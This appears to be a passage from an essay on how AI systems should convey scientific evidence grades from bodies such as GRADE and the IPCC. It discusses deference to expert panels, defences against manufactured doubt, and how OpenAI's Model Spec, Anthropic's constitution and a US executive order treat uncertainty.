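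Al Khourdajie (2025), in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, focuses on the strain on the synthesis. The first IPCC assessment cited a number of studies equal to about 60 percent of the climate research in a major index. For the sixth, the figure was about 15 percent. Al Khourdajie notes that authors may have become more selective, but they may also have missed important findings. He wants experts to use AI to search, screen and map the literature but to make the judgments themselves, including their collective confidence levels. The IPCC could build such tools itself or assess AI-made analyses that others publish.

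One of his reasons for leaving the judgments to people is that AI tools can't appraise the quality of studies or weigh conflicting findings. That was roughly true of the products he described in September 2025, but it could stop being true as models improve. The argument about legitimacy doesn't depend on how good the models are, and it supports quoting the IPCC's wording exactly. Buck and colleagues also suggest that an official chatbot could reproduce paragraphs verbatim, and they fear that AI intermediaries will otherwise dilute the panel's careful language about uncertainty.

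### If the model judges better than the panel

Deferring to a panel makes answers less accurate if a model's judgments become more accurate than the panel's. Suppose the model and the panel disagree on 20 of 100 yes-or-no claims, and later trials show that the model was right on 14 of them. Reporting only the panel's view would give 6 correct answers on those 20 claims, instead of the 14 from reporting only the model's.

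No published test shows that any model is in this position. To find out, researchers would have to compare a model's grades with the results of later trials.

Even a model that did well would be hard to trust. Software can check a mathematical proof line by line, whoever wrote it, but it can't check this way whether two cholera trials disagree enough to lower a grade. Users would therefore have to rely on the model's record, which might not carry over to new subjects, just as Ibis0's training mostly didn't.

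One sensible approach is for the system to report the panel's grade first, then its own assessment, clearly labeled and accompanied by its record on similar claims. It might write, "Cochrane rated this evidence as low certainty in 2019. Two larger trials have since found the same benefit, and this system would now rate it as moderate." Readers can then see the panel's judgment and why the system departs from it, and they can check that reason. This is consistent with the advice of Evans and colleagues that AI systems should be free to propose alternative views, and that those who judge truthfulness shouldn't rely too heavily on precedent.

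### Weak grades and manufactured doubt

An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". Somebody with the same aim today could create doubt by accurately quoting low evidence grades.

A lobbyist would find GRADE of little use for casting doubt on whether smoking causes lung cancer, because the effect is large enough to raise the observational evidence from low to high certainty. But the US Surgeon General estimated in 2006 that living with a smoker raises a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 20 to 30 percent, which is too small an effect to raise the grade. Unless raters upgraded the evidence on secondhand smoke for a dose-response gradient, a lobbyist could truthfully say that it is of low certainty.

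The cancer agency IARC puts secondhand smoke in Group 1, partly because it contains the same carcinogens that smokers inhale. A graded answer should include this too, since GRADE leaves out much of what is known about how smoke causes cancer. It should also give the best estimate of the effect alongside the grade, because "low certainty" alone leaves the reader to guess whether that estimate is zero.

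Another defence is to grade the opposite claim too. People who exploit doubt usually demand strong evidence that something is harmful but none that it is safe. Reporting that the evidence for harm is of low certainty, and that no body of studies supports safety any better, keeps the low grade from favouring one side.

People also don't need high certainty to act. A precaution that costs c and would prevent a loss of L is worth taking, on average, if the probability p that the danger is real satisfies:

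p × L > c, or p > c / L

If a ventilation system costs $1,000 and the illness it might prevent would cost $50,000, the system is worth buying if the probability that it prevents the illness is above 2 percent. An evidence grade doesn't give that probability, but the system can still be worth buying when the evidence is weak. An answer about a possible danger should therefore separate the strength of the evidence from the decision whether to act.

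These additions make an answer longer, and someone who wants to mislead can crop them out of a screenshot. But the alternative, overstating weak evidence so that nobody can exploit its weakness, fails as soon as somebody reads the studies.

### What developers and governments ask for

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the October 2026 version, which has five core values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means "being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about". Models should still approach questions objectively by default. A user can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one because it guesses the user would like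 to hear it.

In the more detailed October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to express uncertainty in everyday language whenever this would or should affect what the user does, and to give percentages only if asked. It also told them to give each position attention in proportion to its acceptance and "evidential support". It counted withholding facts that would materially change a user's understanding as lying by omission. By that standard, a model that quotes a grade accurately but leaves out a newer trial that contradicts it is being dishonest.

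That version also ranks possible answers, from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. OpenAI gave no sizes for the gaps, and the sizes matter. Suppose the five outcomes score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −k, and the model has a probability p of being right. Hedging scores better on average only if:

p − (1 − p) > 2p − k(1 − p), which simplifies to k > 1 / (1 − p)

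With equal gaps, the penalty for a confident error, k, is 2, so a model that is 80 percent sure scores better by sounding certain. Hedging scores better at 80 percent only if k is more than 5. Training a model on a ranking with equal gaps would teach it to stop hedging once it was more than 50 percent sure. Graded answers avoid part of this problem, because a model can be confident and right in stating that the evidence is weak.

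Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the new version in which OpenAI warns against a model "substituting its own judgment" for a person's. The passage is about what people want, not what is true, but in it OpenAI also encourages models to point out information that might change someone's mind. A system that shows the evidence grade and leaves the decision to the user provides such information without substituting its judgment for theirs.

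In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be "calibrated and transparent about its own confidence and reasoning". It also says that seeking the truth can require disagreeing with experts. A model would fall short of this if it only ever repeated a panel's grade, but not if it reported the grade and then explained where its own view differed.

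The US executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, issued in July 2025, sets a standard for the language models that federal agencies buy. Its "truth-seeking" principle requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance telling agencies to write the order's principles into their contracts and to collect documents from vendors, such as descriptions of the model and its acceptable uses.

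| Standard | Uncertainty about what? | How should a model measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Mainly what the model knows | The 2025 version gives causes of uncertainty and sample phrases, but no scale |
| Anthropic's constitution | The model's own confidence | By calibration, with no scale for evidence |
| US order | The available information | No method, and no definition of "reliable" |

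The two companies' standards mostly address the model's confidence, while the government's comes closer to addressing the certainty of the evidence. A model can meet the companies' standards by expressing uncertainty, without saying anything about the research. None of the three standards mentions GRADE or the IPCC's scales, though a graded answer would be one way to meet each of them.

OpenAI reports that GPT-4o followed an earlier version of its Model Spec in 72 percent of its tests and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. These rates cover everything in the document, including tone and personality, so they don't show how well the models handle uncertainty.

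A published grade would give practical protection to a company that sells to the US government. If an agency asked why a model had labeled a finding uncertain, the company could cite the reviewers' reasons instead of defending its own opinion. This would work better for drugs than for the climate, because the US government announced in January 2026 that it was withdrawing from the IPCC. A company that cited the panel's "high confidence" might have to argue about whether the panel counts as reliable.
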